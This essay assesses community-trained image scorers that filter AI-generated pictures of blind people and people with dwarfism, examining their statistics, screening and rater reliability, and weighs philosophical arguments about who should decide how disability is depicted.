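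LLaVAScore is the fairest comparison because it did best overall among the existing measures. The Community Scorers beat it by 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16. If there were no real difference, the probabilities of gaps this large would be about 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, but making three comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, so the researchers divided the threshold by three (the Bonferroni correction), to about 0.017. All three probabilities are above that, so none of the gaps is statistically significant. The Community Scorers may well be better, since all three gaps favor them, but about 100 pictures per community are too few to establish it. For the blind and low-vision community, CAIRE, at 0.17, came closer to the Community Scorer than LLaVAScore did.

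Training improved Phi-4 significantly in every community. Agreement rose steadily as the researchers added ratings, and even a small number helped, but an organisation with time for only 50 ratings would get a less reliable scorer.

Neither comparison shows that the ratings had to come from a disability organisation. The researchers could ask non-disabled crowd annotators to rate the same 300 pictures, train Phi-4 on those ratings, and compare how well this version and the one trained on the lead's ratings predict the lead's judgements. If the two did equally well, most of the gain would come from training on these generators' pictures. The version trained on the lead's ratings would probably do better, because disabled and non-disabled people rated ableist comments differently, but nobody seems to have run this test on pictures.

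If one generator draws worse pictures than the other two, a scorer could also do well by learning to recognise that generator's style and mark it down, without learning anything about canes or footstools. This would raise tau in this test but would not help with a fourth generator. Thieme and colleagues had already warned that scorers trained on three generators might not work for others. The published ratings record which generator drew each picture, so anyone can calculate tau separately for each generator and check whether the agreement remains.

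### Filtering 200 pictures

The researchers then used the scorers to filter the test pictures, so that a user would see only those scored 4 or 5. They counted a picture as good if the lead had rated it 4 or 5 and as bad if the lead had rated it 1 or 2.

Before training, Phi-4 kept 95% to 100% of the pictures, whether good or bad. It gave nearly everything a high score, which also explains why its tau was close to zero. The Community Scorers kept only 20% to 50% of the bad pictures, depending on the community, and 69% to 90% of the good ones.

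Suppose a generator draws 100 good pictures and 100 bad ones:

| | Good pictures shown | Bad pictures shown | Bad share of what users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Filter, best case | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Filter, worst case | 69 | 50 | 42% |

The best and worst cases combine the ends of the two ranges, so they are limits and may not match any one community. In the worst case, the filter rejects 31 good pictures and users still see almost as many bad pictures as good ones. In the best case, fewer than one in five of the pictures users see are bad. In both cases, the developer must generate nearly two pictures for each one shown, which makes pictures of disabled people slower and more expensive to produce.

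The results also depend on how many bad pictures the generator draws. If a better generator drew 90 good pictures and 10 bad ones, the same filter would remove 5 to 8 of the bad pictures and 9 to 28 of the good ones. The share of bad pictures would fall from 10% to between 2% and 7%, but the filter would block more good pictures than bad. A developer should therefore measure the filter again whenever the generator improves, and be ready to switch it off.

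The paper reports that the Community Scorers let through significantly fewer bad pictures than untrained Phi-4, but so would a filter that rejected half of all pictures at random. A more informative measure is the gap between the shares of good and bad pictures that each scorer keeps. This gap is at least 19 percentage points in every community, so the scorers are doing more than rejecting at random. A harder test would compare them with LLaVAScore, with its cut-off set to reject about as many pictures.

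A cut-off of 4 also blocks every picture that the scorer predicts the lead would give a 3, which the rating screen defines as "neutral". No lead said that users should never see a neutral picture. The researchers chose the cut-off using ratings they had set aside, and found that mid-range cut-offs best balanced removing bad pictures with keeping good ones. But how many good pictures are worth losing to stop one bad one is a value judgement, and an organisation might make it differently for a children's textbook than for a private sketch.

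A smaller technical worry is that the paper lists a "temperature" of 1.0 for the scorer, a setting at which language models usually choose their answers partly at random. If the scorer works that way, the same picture could get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, and chance would determine whether a user sees it. Having the model always give its most likely score would fix this.

### The pictures the leads never rated

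Before any lead saw the pictures, specialists removed the ones they considered clearly offensive. Their list covered sexual or violent content, malformed bodies, pictures that left out the disability, and demeaning clichés such as a blindfold on a blind person or pointed ears on someone with dwarfism. Thieme and colleagues also mention removing pictures that infantilised people with dwarfism.

When a picture failed, the researchers generated another from the same prompt, up to ten times. If all ten failed, they picked one of the ten at random, as long as it wasn't sexual or violent. Offensive pictures could still reach a lead, but mainly when the generator rarely produced an inoffensive one. If half of its pictures for a prompt are offensive, there is about a 0.1% chance that all ten will be, compared with about 35% if nine in ten are offensive.

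The screening spared the leads unpleasant pictures, and it may also have made their ratings more useful, because a model can learn very little from ratings if nearly every picture deserves a 1. Johnson, Hamna and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities* that methods for checking automatic measures fail when researchers can't obtain a range of good and bad pictures, a problem they call "shades of bad".

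But screening also means that the specialists made the clearest rejections, and each community judged mostly what was left. Someone looking at the finished scorer could easily assume that the organisation had made all the decisions about what to reject. Nobody has reported how many pictures the specialists removed. The number could be large, because when Xu and colleagues had specialists label pictures from the same generators and libraries, about a third broke their guidelines. The two lists of faults overlap only in part, though, since a badly held cane breaks the guidelines but wouldn't have been screened out.

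The scorer is also affected, because it learned from few examples of the worst pictures, and perhaps none for some faults. It might give a picture of a blindfolded cook a 1, or it might give it a 4, since the kitchen could be realistic, the cook dignified and the match to the prompt obvious. The filtering results don't show which, because the specialists screened the test pictures as well. A filter in a real product would have to score unscreened pictures, and there is no evidence yet of how many bad ones it would let through.

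A developer could add a second filter before the scorer to catch what the specialists caught by hand. This may work for dwarfism, but the best automatic check against the blindness guidelines missed more than half of the harmful pictures.

Missing disability is the most debatable item on the specialists' list. The specialists would probably have removed the earlier picture of a cook chopping onions as an erasure, because it shows no sign of blindness. The picture would be acceptable under the guidelines that Xu and colleagues used, although the two research teams share several members. A blind person's opinion would be worth having in such a case, and the screening may have prevented the lead from giving one. Some such pictures evidently got through, because the leads marked down pictures in which they couldn't recognise the disability.

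The researchers could close much of this gap without showing anyone more offensive pictures. They could run the scorers on the pictures that the specialists removed and count how many pass. They could also ask the leads about categories in words, with questions that are easy to answer, such as "Should we always reject a picture of a blind person in a blindfold?" and "Should we reject a picture of a blind cook if nothing shows that he is blind?" If a lead says yes to the first and no to the second, the researchers can add the removed blindfold pictures to the training data as 1s and let the lead rate the pictures of cooks.

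### One rater, six months apart

According to Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, "community members" review and rate the generated pictures. In this study, each community's lead rated them alone, though the leads had consulted other members when choosing themes for their libraries. Whether or not an organisation can give one person that authority, nobody can tell the community's standard from the lead's own taste when there is only one rater. If the American lead dislikes dim lighting, the scorer that represents more than 7,500 members will learn to give dimly lit pictures lower scores.

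The paper links a weaker pattern in the blind community's results to more varied and complex preferences within that community. But one person gave all of that community's ratings, so disagreement between members can't have directly caused the weaker pattern. It seems more likely that the faults are harder for a small model to detect. A cane held at the wrong angle takes up few pixels, while someone's height relative to a table is easy to see. Xu and colleagues similarly found that extra training examples helped a lot for dwarfism but hardly at all for blindness.

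Six months after first rating the pictures, the lead for the blind and low-vision community rated some of them again. The researchers compared the two rounds using *weighted kappa*, a version of kappa for scales that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so changing a 1 to a 5 counts sixteen times as much as changing a 1 to a 2. The result was 0.54, which the paper calls moderate, and most of the changes were by a single point. A scorer can't be expected to agree with a person much better than that person agrees with himself, but this scorer's weighted kappa with the lead was only 0.24 on the test pictures. The other two leads didn't repeat their ratings, so the same comparison can't be made for the dwarfism scorers.

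The paper shows some of the pictures whose ratings changed. In several, the lead lowered the score after noticing a fault he had missed the first time, such as a blindfold. The researchers interpret this as the lead learning to judge more carefully. He also had fewer pictures to rate in the second round, so he may have been less tired.

If he did become more careful, the first round of ratings, which the scorer was trained on, is the less reliable one. An easy remedy would be to treat the first 50 or so ratings as practice and have the lead repeat them at the end. Splitting the work into short sessions would also help. A second rater from the same organisation could score 100 of the same pictures, which would show how much of the standard the two share.

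### What a filter does to variety

Even a filter that perfectly copied a lead's judgment would check only one picture at a time. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't measure diversity, and a filter can reduce diversity without making an obvious mistake.

Suppose a generator draws 100 acceptable pictures of blind cooks, 60 with a white cane and 40 without. The scorer has learned that pictures with a recognisable sign of blindness get better ratings, so it passes 80% of the pictures with canes and 20% of the others. Users then see 48 pictures with canes and 8 without. The share with canes has risen from 60% to 86%, so users see few blind people who put their canes away at home.

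Raters also cannot use a single score to express "sometimes", which was the American lead's view of "separation staring". If she rated such scenes 4, the filter would let any number of them through, while a 2 would remove nearly all of them.

Developers can measure the effect without new ratings. They could generate a few hundred pictures from prompts like "A blind person cooking", run the filter, and tally the canes, ages, settings and devices before and after. If the filtered set is much less varied, they could keep the best-scoring pictures of each of several kinds rather than everything above a single cut-off. Somebody would have to choose the kinds, and the themes and sub-themes the organisations wrote for their libraries would be a good place to start.

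## What could give a group the right to decide

A developer can train a filter on anyone's ratings. Whether it has good reason to prefer a blind person's ratings to those of a contractor or its own staff depends on what it wants the ratings for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a language model on people's judgments.) Coyne writes about text but says almost all of his analysis extends to any method that trains on preferences, including direct preference optimization (DPO).

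### Three roles for a rater

In the simplest role, *extension*, designers hire people to judge pictures as the designers would, because they can't look at every picture themselves. A designer can overrule a rater who disagrees, since the rater's job is to apply the designer's view. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

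Raters may take on this role even when nobody intends it. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on several weeks at two annotation companies and 24 interviews. It describes labelling for computer vision as beginning when clients turn their own needs into instructions.

Raters who give *evidence* tell the designers something new. This may be a fact, such as whether blind people wear blindfolds to cook, or a group's views, such as whether blind people mind a picture with no cane in it. A designer who disagrees with a rater in a position to know has reason to reconsider, just as a driver does when a local says the road is closed.

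Raters with *authority* give the designers a reason to act whether or not the designers are persuaded. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. He requires that the group be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers agree to follow its decisions.

The table applies the roles to the picture of a cook in a blindfold.

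| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the staff would | Does this break our policy? | Compare them with labels the staff wrote | A yes-or-no label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know how blind people cook | Do blind people cook like this? | See whether knowledgeable raters agree | A majority is usually enough |
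| Evidence about a group's views | A representative sample of the group | Would most blind people object to this? | Don't penalise disagreement | Keep the percentage who object |
| Authority | A random or representative panel | Should the generator be able to produce this? | Don't penalise disagreement | Use a fair rule, which needs its own defence |

In the invented vote, 90% of the disabled annotators preferred the image of the cook feeling the raised dots on a dial, and 70% of the other annotators preferred the image of the cook in the blindfold. If the developer is using the vote to learn how blind people cook, including the other annotators can make the result less accurate.

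The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows why. If voters judge independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer when each voter is more likely than not to be right, and less likely to reach it when each is more likely to be wrong. If the dial picture is the accurate one, the majority in a group of three disabled annotators would choose it about 97% of the time, while the majority in a group of eleven other annotators would choose it about 8% of the time.

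Under the authority model, the result depends on whom the raters represent. A panel that represents the public would choose the blindfold, and one that represents disabled people would choose the dial. Coyne has the general population in mind, so anyone who wants disabled people to decide also needs to argue that they are the relevant population.

The roles of evidence and authority can work together. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because a court picks jurors at random. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a developer that selects raters for agreeing with it removes their independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the developer simply wants to follow what blind people think.

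### How a project can undermine itself

Coyne describes three failures that result from confusing the roles. The first, *self-defeat*, occurs when one part of a project works against another. A company might recruit blind people to learn what its sighted staff overlook, then drop the recruits whose answers differ from the staff's. Averaging can also defeat a project's purpose. If a project recruits people with different disabilities to learn about different harms, then averages their scores, a fault that only the deaf rater noticed will almost disappear.

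*Fragmentation* starts with a vague instruction. If raters are told to "Rate how good this picture is", one may apply what she takes to be company policy, another his own taste, and another a guess about what blind people would think. Coyne suspects this partly explains why raters so often disagree. Asking raters separately about their own reactions and other people's, as in DIVE, reduces the problem.

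*Misattribution* happens when a developer's public account of its labels doesn't match how it made them. A company could announce that blind people decide which pictures of blindness it rejects, while its staff choose the cut-off and discard ratings they consider too strict. If the filter failed, people might blame the blind raters for the staff's decisions. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

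### Matching the role to the question

Coyne mainly recommends dividing labelling into separate questions and choosing the raters' role in each. Some standards, such as the correct dose of a drug, don't depend on what anyone thinks, and raters should give evidence about them. Other standards, which Coyne thinks include offensiveness, consist of what a community believes, and raters should give evidence about those beliefs. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, either the designers or a body with authority has to decide.

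Pictures of blind cooks raise three kinds of question. Evidence can settle whether a blindfold is a mistake, because blind people don't cook in blindfolds. Whether a picture of a blind cook waiting in a dim kitchen is demeaning depends on what people find demeaning. A developer can ask them, but it must first decide whether to ask blind people or everybody. Evidence can't settle whether to reject a picture of a cook with no sign of blindness, because the picture contains no error and sensible people disagree about it.

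For questions that evidence can't settle, Coyne counts a company's property rights in its product and its need to protect its reputation as reasons to let it decide matters of style. If the company keeps the decision, somebody is also answerable for it. But decisions with large public effects are more legitimate when a representative body makes them. He recommends extension for a chatbot's tone of voice and authority for political controversy. The colour of kitchen tiles in an image is a matter of style, like tone of voice, but there is a public effect when blind people disappear from pictures of kitchens.

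If separate raters judge accuracy, respect and style, someone still has to decide how much each score counts. Coyne says designers should ask which role suits that decision too, which is consistent but gives them little help in choosing who should make it.

### The argument from knowledge

The most familiar argument for relying on disabled people is that they know more:

1. Some faults in a picture are visible only to someone who knows how people with that disability live.
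2. People with the disability are more likely than others to know this.
3. A developer should rely on the people most likely to know.

It follows that a developer should rely on people with the disability to find those faults.

The claim that disabled people are more likely to know which depictions should be rejected draws on *standpoint theory*, which feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding developed. The theory holds that people's social position affects what they can notice. A blind tenant has to understand both her sighted landlord and her flat touchscreen oven, while the landlord can get by without learning what the oven is like for her. Many standpoint theorists add that people gain this insight only by reflecting on their situation, often together.

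Coyne applies the theory to labelling. He says that often only people in the right position can anticipate how a decision will harm them. He thinks diversity matters more than proportional representation here, because the aim is to catch many kinds of harm. A developer checking pictures of canes therefore needs several cane users, no matter how small a share of the population they are.

Research on well-being offers some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate, though in most studies they rate it somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate their own. A non-disabled rater who finds an image of a contented blind cook unrealistic may be underestimating disabled people's quality of life in the same way.

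One objection is that disability is too varied for the argument to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the category includes blindness, muscular dystrophy, depression and chronic pain, and that even one diagnosis affects people differently depending on when it began, how severe it is and what they want from life. The argument still works if the developer recruits several people with the disability shown in the picture, not just disabled people in general.

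Even the right person's experience is a better guide to some questions than to others. Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, asks how far others should trust what disabled people say about their own well-being. He thinks a disabled person's experience is a strong guide to whether she values being disabled, a weaker guide to whether the disability makes her worse off, and an even weaker guide to how disabled people fare in general.

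Statements about pictures weaken in much the same way. A blind woman can say with confidence, "I don't cook like that." If she says that blind people in general don't, she is going beyond her own experience. If she says the picture will make people think blind people are helpless, she is predicting what sighted viewers will think, which a survey of those viewers could test better.

Marsh also notes that disabled people's accounts are mixed. He quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily. She writes that, whatever good comes of living with it, "the disorder itself is not good". A rater who wants every picture to convey pride might reject one that Dollar would consider honest.

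Another objection is that disabled people know their own lives, but their preferences may be unreliable. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone has adjusted it to fit limited options. Jon Elster's example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster thinks the fault is that the fox formed the preference without reflection, while Martha Nussbaum thinks it is that the fox has settled for something worse. A sceptic might say that a blind person who likes pictures of contented blind cooks has talked herself into contentment, so her ratings are a poor guide to what blindness is like.

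The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that the Nussbaum version begs the question, because a sceptic can use it to dismiss a preference for a disabled life only by assuming that such a life is worse. She adds that the reasoning proves too much, because someone could use it to dismiss gay people who say they are happy being gay. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she notes that many disabled people don't find it obvious that disability is bad, and may doubt that the majority has much insight into a minority's well-being.

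Marsh thinks the comparison with gay people is weaker than it looks. A sceptic can apply the reasoning to disability alone, because she doesn't believe being gay makes a life worse. He replies instead that everyone adapts. If adaptation discredits a blind person's report that her life is good, it should also discredit the sceptic's report about her own life, and few sceptics want to go that far. He adds that wrongly dismissing people's accounts of their lives can hurt and disrespect them, which is a reason to lean towards trust when uncertain.

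Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes two ways an adaptive preference can mislead. It may be a poor guide to the person's own interests or to just policy, and in the second case the person needn't be irrational. Suppose a blind man doesn't mind that blind people never appear in pictures of offices, because he never expected them to. His indifference is understandable, but it doesn't justify leaving blind people out.

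The objection about adaptation applies to only some judgments about pictures. Getting used to blindness doesn't change whether a cane in a picture touches the ground. Adaptation could make raters too fond of cheerful pictures or too tolerant of being left out, so a developer should ask raters to explain their ratings. But the objection gives no reason to prefer non-disabled raters, who have also adapted to their own circumstances and know less about canes.

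The argument from knowledge shows that disabled people are the best witnesses on many questions, but not that they are entitled to decide. A sighted instructor who has taught people to use canes for 20 years might be as good a witness about canes. And no witness can settle whether to reject the image of the cook with no sign of blindness, because that isn't a question of fact.

### The argument from stakes

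According to the argument from stakes, people should have more say in decisions that affect them more. A village below a planned dam, for example, has a stronger claim to be heard than a distant city. Bad depictions of blindness mainly harm blind people. A sighted expert could know everything about blind people's kitchens and still lose nothing if generators put blindfolds in pictures of them. Blind people should therefore have the most say about which depictions of blindness to reject.

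How much say disabled people should have depends partly on how much the pictures harm them. Thieme and colleagues cite research that links media portrayals of disabled people to their access to education and work, but they didn't measure how generated pictures affect either. An effect is plausible, since employers and teachers see these pictures too, but its size is unknown.

People who make or view the pictures also have a stake in the decision. A filter that rejects too much denies pictures to illustrators, teachers and advertisers, and to an actor with dwarfism who wants a poster of herself as King Lear. Audiences have an interest in seeing accurate pictures, and in seeing work that some people disapprove of.

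A defender can answer that most of these people have alternatives, such as rewording the prompt, trying another generator or hiring a photographer, while a blind person can't avoid what strangers have learned to expect of blind people. This is a good answer to an advertiser who just finds blindfolds convenient. It is less convincing for disabled users, who are harmed by both bad pictures and excessive filtering.

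So the argument supports giving disabled people a larger share of the decision, but not all of it. In the invented vote, it gives the developer a reason to count disabled annotators' votes more heavily, but it doesn't show that those votes should carry a third of the total weight, which is what they would need to win. It also implies that a developer should ask disabled people about wrongly blocked pictures, since much of that harm falls on them too.

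### The claim to self-representation

Suppose a company's non-disabled staff judged every picture exactly as blind people would, and no blind person came to any harm. Many blind people could still object that nobody had asked them. The argument behind this objection is:

1. People have a claim to take part in decisions about how others present them to the public.
2. A developer makes such a decision for a whole group when it trains a generator, because it determines what "a blind person" usually looks like.

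The group therefore has a claim to take part in the decision, even if the developer would have decided well without it.

Article 4(3) of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. Article 8 requires governments to combat stereotypes and to encourage the media to portray disabled people in keeping with the convention's purpose.

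Neither article gives an organisation a veto over a picture. Both place duties on governments rather than companies, and the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are based, has signed the convention but not ratified it. But if a government that had ratified it wrote rules for image generators, it would have to involve disabled people's organisations in writing them.

The claim that people should decide how they are depicted is easiest to accept for individuals. Katie Piper had an obvious interest in what people did to pictures of her own face, but a cook in a generated picture isn't a real person. Thieme and colleagues deliberately shifted their focus from how individuals want to appear to how a community presents itself to outsiders, and the image a community chooses may not suit every member.

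Freedom of expression is a more serious objection, and Article 21 of the convention protects it for disabled people. Nobody owns the right to depict blindness, and satirists, novelists and historians sometimes need to show a group in ways its organisations dislike. A historian writing about freak shows may need an illustration of the cruelty, and a disabled comedian may want a picture that a disability organisation would reject. Joanne Jang's argument that AI lab employees shouldn't be the arbiters of what people create also applies to disability organisations' employees.

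The best reply is to distinguish what a user asks for from what the generator adds. Someone who types "a blind person cooking" and gets a blindfold didn't choose the blindfold, so replacing it doesn't silence anyone. Someone who asks for a blindfolded cook in a satirical cartoon did choose it, and an organisation's dislike of the image is a poor reason to refuse. On this view, a group has a strong claim to decide a generator's defaults but a weak claim to decide which specific requests it refuses. Its claim therefore better justifies changing how developers rank pictures in training than blocking requests.

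### The public and the company

If generated pictures affect what everyone sees, perhaps everyone should decide. According to Coyne, a randomly chosen panel of the public has the clearest claim to authority. Such a panel would also avoid an awkward consequence of the argument from self-representation. If blind people have a say over pictures of blind people, police officers might demand the same over pictures of the police. One could reply that police forces already have plenty of influence over their public image, but somebody has to decide which groups qualify, and a public body seems a fairer judge than a company.

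A randomly chosen panel would rarely include members of small groups. One hundred people chosen at random would probably include nobody with dwarfism. Coyne notes that people who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the result partly because they may win on other issues. But people with dwarfism could lose every vote on pictures of dwarfism. Coyne also mentions the view that small minorities should have some influence even when their numbers wouldn't ordinarily earn them a seat.

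A panel could also hear from disabled people before it voted, as a jury hears witnesses. Or it could set general principles for others to apply. In Collective Constitutional AI, a method Coyne discusses, a representative body writes the principles and an AI model applies them. For example, the public might decide that generators shouldn't add signs of pity users didn't request, and disabled people could say what those signs are.

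The case for letting the company decide is that somebody has to answer for the result. A company can correct its filter, compensate people and appear before a regulator, while a volunteer organisation can do little of this for a product it doesn't control. If the company hands over its decisions, each side may blame the other when something goes wrong. Coyne accepts that avoiding this "responsibility gap" is a good reason for developers to keep control.

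Control doesn't guarantee good decisions, as TikTok's rules about disabled users showed. Coyne warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves power with a few designers.

A company can remain responsible for every picture its product shows or blocks without making every judgment itself. Coyne thinks a developer could keep its distance from its raters, as governments do from the independent agencies they set up. The developer could promise to follow an organisation's judgment on certain faults, such as unrequested blindfolds, and publish any exceptions.

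### Whether one lead can have authority

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites Coyne's authority model to justify having a single lead rate each community's pictures. It summarises the model as a person having received authority to speak for a group. Coyne's own version is more demanding. He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just for being an annotator, and says people tend to recoil from giving one randomly chosen individual much authority over them.

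The paper's best defence is that the leads were more than annotators. Coyne accepts that people can gain authority in other ways, including consent and democratic representation. An ambassador can speak for a country without being a random sample of its citizens. A lead could have this kind of authority if the members had authorised the organisation, the organisation had authorised the lead, and the mandate covered the ratings.

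Organisations differ in whether their members have authorised them. People choose to join LPA, but the learners whom Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa supports may have no say in who runs it. The UN committee that monitors the disability convention distinguishes organisations *of* disabled people, which are led by disabled people and have a mostly disabled membership, from organisations *for* disabled people, which may provide services or advocate on their behalf. The trust could be either, depending on who governs it. Thieme and colleagues looked for organisations with defined memberships and established ways of negotiating, but acknowledge that power relations between organisations and their members may vary.

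The paper calls each community's lead its "chosen representative", but it also says the leads volunteered, and it describes no vote by members. It bases a lead's authority mainly on consultation. For example, after his first workshop, the Kenyan blindness organisation's lead consulted more than 50 people on field trips.

That work makes him a much better witness, but it doesn't make him a representative, any more than interviewing 50 blind people gives a journalist the right to decide for them. The people he consulted were also discussing photographs for a library. The paper doesn't report that anyone asked them whether he could reject generated pictures on their behalf, or whether a company could apply his standards to blind people in other countries.

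Coyne's second condition, that the designers agree to follow the raters, isn't met either. No developer has promised to use the scores, and the researchers and specialists kept several decisions for themselves. One was whether to reject pictures that erase disability entirely. Evidence can't fully settle that question, so a community's authority would matter most there. A company that advertised such a filter as the community's own decision would be misattributing the decision.

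The paper also treats the ratings partly as evidence. It interprets the Kenyan lead's changed scores as a sign that he had become better at finding faults, which is possible only if there were faults to find. This approach is coherent, since Coyne allows evidence and authority to mix, as they do in a jury. But the ratings are much better established as evidence than as authority.

The single overall score conflicts with Coyne's main recommendation because it combines a badly held cane, a gloomy mood and an invisible disability, which may call for different roles. The researchers justify the single score by citing Diebold and Tan's *When Is Data Annotation Participatory?* (2026). According to the researchers' summary of that paper, participation depends on authority over how a problem is framed, such as the power to define categories. By that standard, rating a picture on several scales wouldn't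 count as participation if researchers had chosen the scales.

By that test, the organisations participated most when they chose the themes of their libraries, and less when they rated pictures that others had generated and screened. An organisation could satisfy both Coyne's advice and this test by naming its own scales. The leads found separate scores difficult, so the organisation might need a few workshops first. Jungs de Almeida, D'Ignazio and Suresh (2026) took a similar approach to news stories about gender-related violence. They worked with journalists and activists through repeated rounds of labelling and treated them as collaborators with their own expertise.

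The disability organisations already have firmer authority over their photographs. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes a modular licence that the three communities used to write terms for their own image collections. Anyone who relies on such a licence has to follow its terms even if they disagree, whereas no developer has to follow a lead's rating.

A mandate for ratings could have similar force. LPA's members could authorise a panel for a fixed term, specify which pictures it may judge and for which users, and choose its members by lot so that the best-connected people don't fill every seat. A random panel of 25 would have about a 93% chance of including someone from a given subgroup that makes up a tenth of the membership, while a single lead chosen at random would have a 10% chance of belonging to it. A developer would also have to sign an agreement to follow the panel's decisions within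 those limits. Without that agreement, a developer should treat a lead's ratings as well-informed evidence. It may weigh them against other evidence, but it needs a good reason to disregard them.

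## When disabled people disagree about a depiction

A developer that chooses a panel by lot still has to decide what to do when the panel splits. Disabled people disagree about pictures for many reasons, and more information would resolve only some of these disagreements. Disagreement matters most when a rule that some disabled people wanted stops another disabled person from getting a picture of her own life.

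### What people disagree about

Disabled people sometimes disagree about whether to show disability at all. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should treat disabled people's experience as expertise. It reports that many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep every repetition, partly to make stuttering seem normal. It also describes how people who stutter often hide it, for example by replacing a word they are about to get stuck on. There is a similar choice about whether generated images should show white canes and hearing aids, and neither answer suits everybody.

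People who want an image to show disability visibly may still disagree about how. Many deaf people who sign regard themselves as a linguistic and cultural minority, not as people who lack hearing. They might see a hearing aid as a medical symbol and prefer a picture of two people signing. Signers also disagree about which kinds of signing are legitimate. Critics often describe Signing Exact English, a system for representing English by hand, as ableist, but many signers use parts of such systems because deaf schools have taught them.

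Disabled people also disagree about whether pictures should show hardship or aspiration. The American dwarfism organisation's lead wanted some pictures to show strangers staring. Thieme and colleagues report that members of all three organisations asked for pictures of disabled professionals, and members of the two Kenyan ones also wanted to counter the belief that disabled people can't raise a family. Such pictures counter a real prejudice, but a collection full of them would rarely show someone too ill to work. Tang and colleagues also describe mental health communities whose members treat changing emotions as part of who they are, not as symptoms to reduce. They could find a picture of constant cheerfulness as false as a gloomy one.

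The three libraries cover blindness and dwarfism, so no organisation spoke for people with intellectual disabilities, mental illness or chronic pain. Their absence can make a rule look uncontroversial. For example, it is reasonable to mark down a picture of someone with dwarfism if the disability isn't recognisable, but the same rule would reject most accurate pictures of people with intellectual disabilities, because an intellectual disability often doesn't show.

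People with intellectual disabilities may need plainer questions, more time and a supporter who doesn't answer for them to take part in these decisions. Parents and care staff often speak on their behalf and may want something different. A mother campaigning for services might choose a picture that shows how much help her son needs, while he might choose one of himself in his own flat.

### Who can speak for whom

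In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She worries that a speaker's social position affects both what they say and whether others believe it, and that privileged people who speak for others often reinforce the oppression they mean to oppose. Alcoff gives the example of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote stories in the first person as an Indigenous woman. In 1988 a group of Indigenous writers, who objected to the effect of her work but did not question her intentions, asked her to make room for them, and she agreed.

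Alcoff points out that even if people speak only for their own group, they still have to decide how narrowly to define it. She is half white American and half Panamanian, and doesn't fit neatly into either group. Similarly, a woman who uses a wheelchair after a spinal injury may not be able to speak for someone whose muscles are slowly weakening.

Keeping quiet isn't a solution either, as when a developer says that only disabled people may judge pictures of disability, without asking any of them. Alcoff describes a similar case. Her university invited a well-known theorist to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism, but he announced that as a white man he couldn't speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives involved, and lectured on architecture instead.

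Alcoff thinks election or explicit permission gives a representative some right to speak but doesn't solve every problem. She recommends that speakers examine their motives, consider how their position changes the meaning of their words, remain accountable to the people they speak for, and look at the actual effects of what they say. An organisation's lead could remain accountable by showing members a sample of the pictures a filter blocks in their name and changing the ratings if they object.

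The philosopher Wendy Salkin defends unelected representatives, with reservations. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, she says they can draw attention to groups that elected politicians neglect. An outsider may even be the better choice when it is risky for members to identify themselves. For example, an employee who hides her bipolar disorder at work might not want to join a public panel on pictures of it. But "one cannot, after all, impeach the unelected," who can favour some members over others or pursue their own aims.

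Salkin also describes people whom others push into the role of spokesperson. For example, the only blind employee at an image company might say that a picture looks fine to her, and a week later her colleagues are saying that blind people have approved it. Townsend and Lupin note that people can keep treating her as a spokesperson even when neither she nor the group accepts her as one. Salkin puts most of the responsibility on the listeners, who should stop treating one person's opinion as a mandate.

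### Who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to the common practice of respecting marginalised people by deferring to whichever of them is present. A journalist once offered him a story about a poor community because he is Black and she isn't, but he hadn't grown up in such a community either. He was a professor and the child of skilled immigrants, and he suspected that if he had grown up there, they would never have been on the phone.

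Táíwò's argument has three steps:

1. Education, money and connections determine who gets into rooms where people make decisions.
2. The members of a marginalised group who get in therefore tend to differ from those who don't, often in the very respects that matter.
3. Deferring to whoever is in the room gives power to the group's most advantaged members.

He calls the result *elite capture*. Disability projects have similar filters. Nobody from the countryside took part in the workshop where urban blind Kenyans worried about rural pictures. Pride can also be a filter. Tang and colleagues take their title from "crip", a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed, and acknowledge that claiming the word can reflect privilege.

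Táíwò accepts part of the case for deference. The person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room, and deference is often better than what happened before. It also gives attention and respect to people used to being ignored. His argument does not support returning the decision to a company's staff, who were selected even more narrowly.

Thieme and colleagues also reply that working through organisations lets communities decide whose voices the data include. The Kenyan lead's later visits to blind farmers show that an organisation can reach people who would never have come to a workshop. But he made those visits because he chose to, and whoever runs the organisation still decides whom to include.

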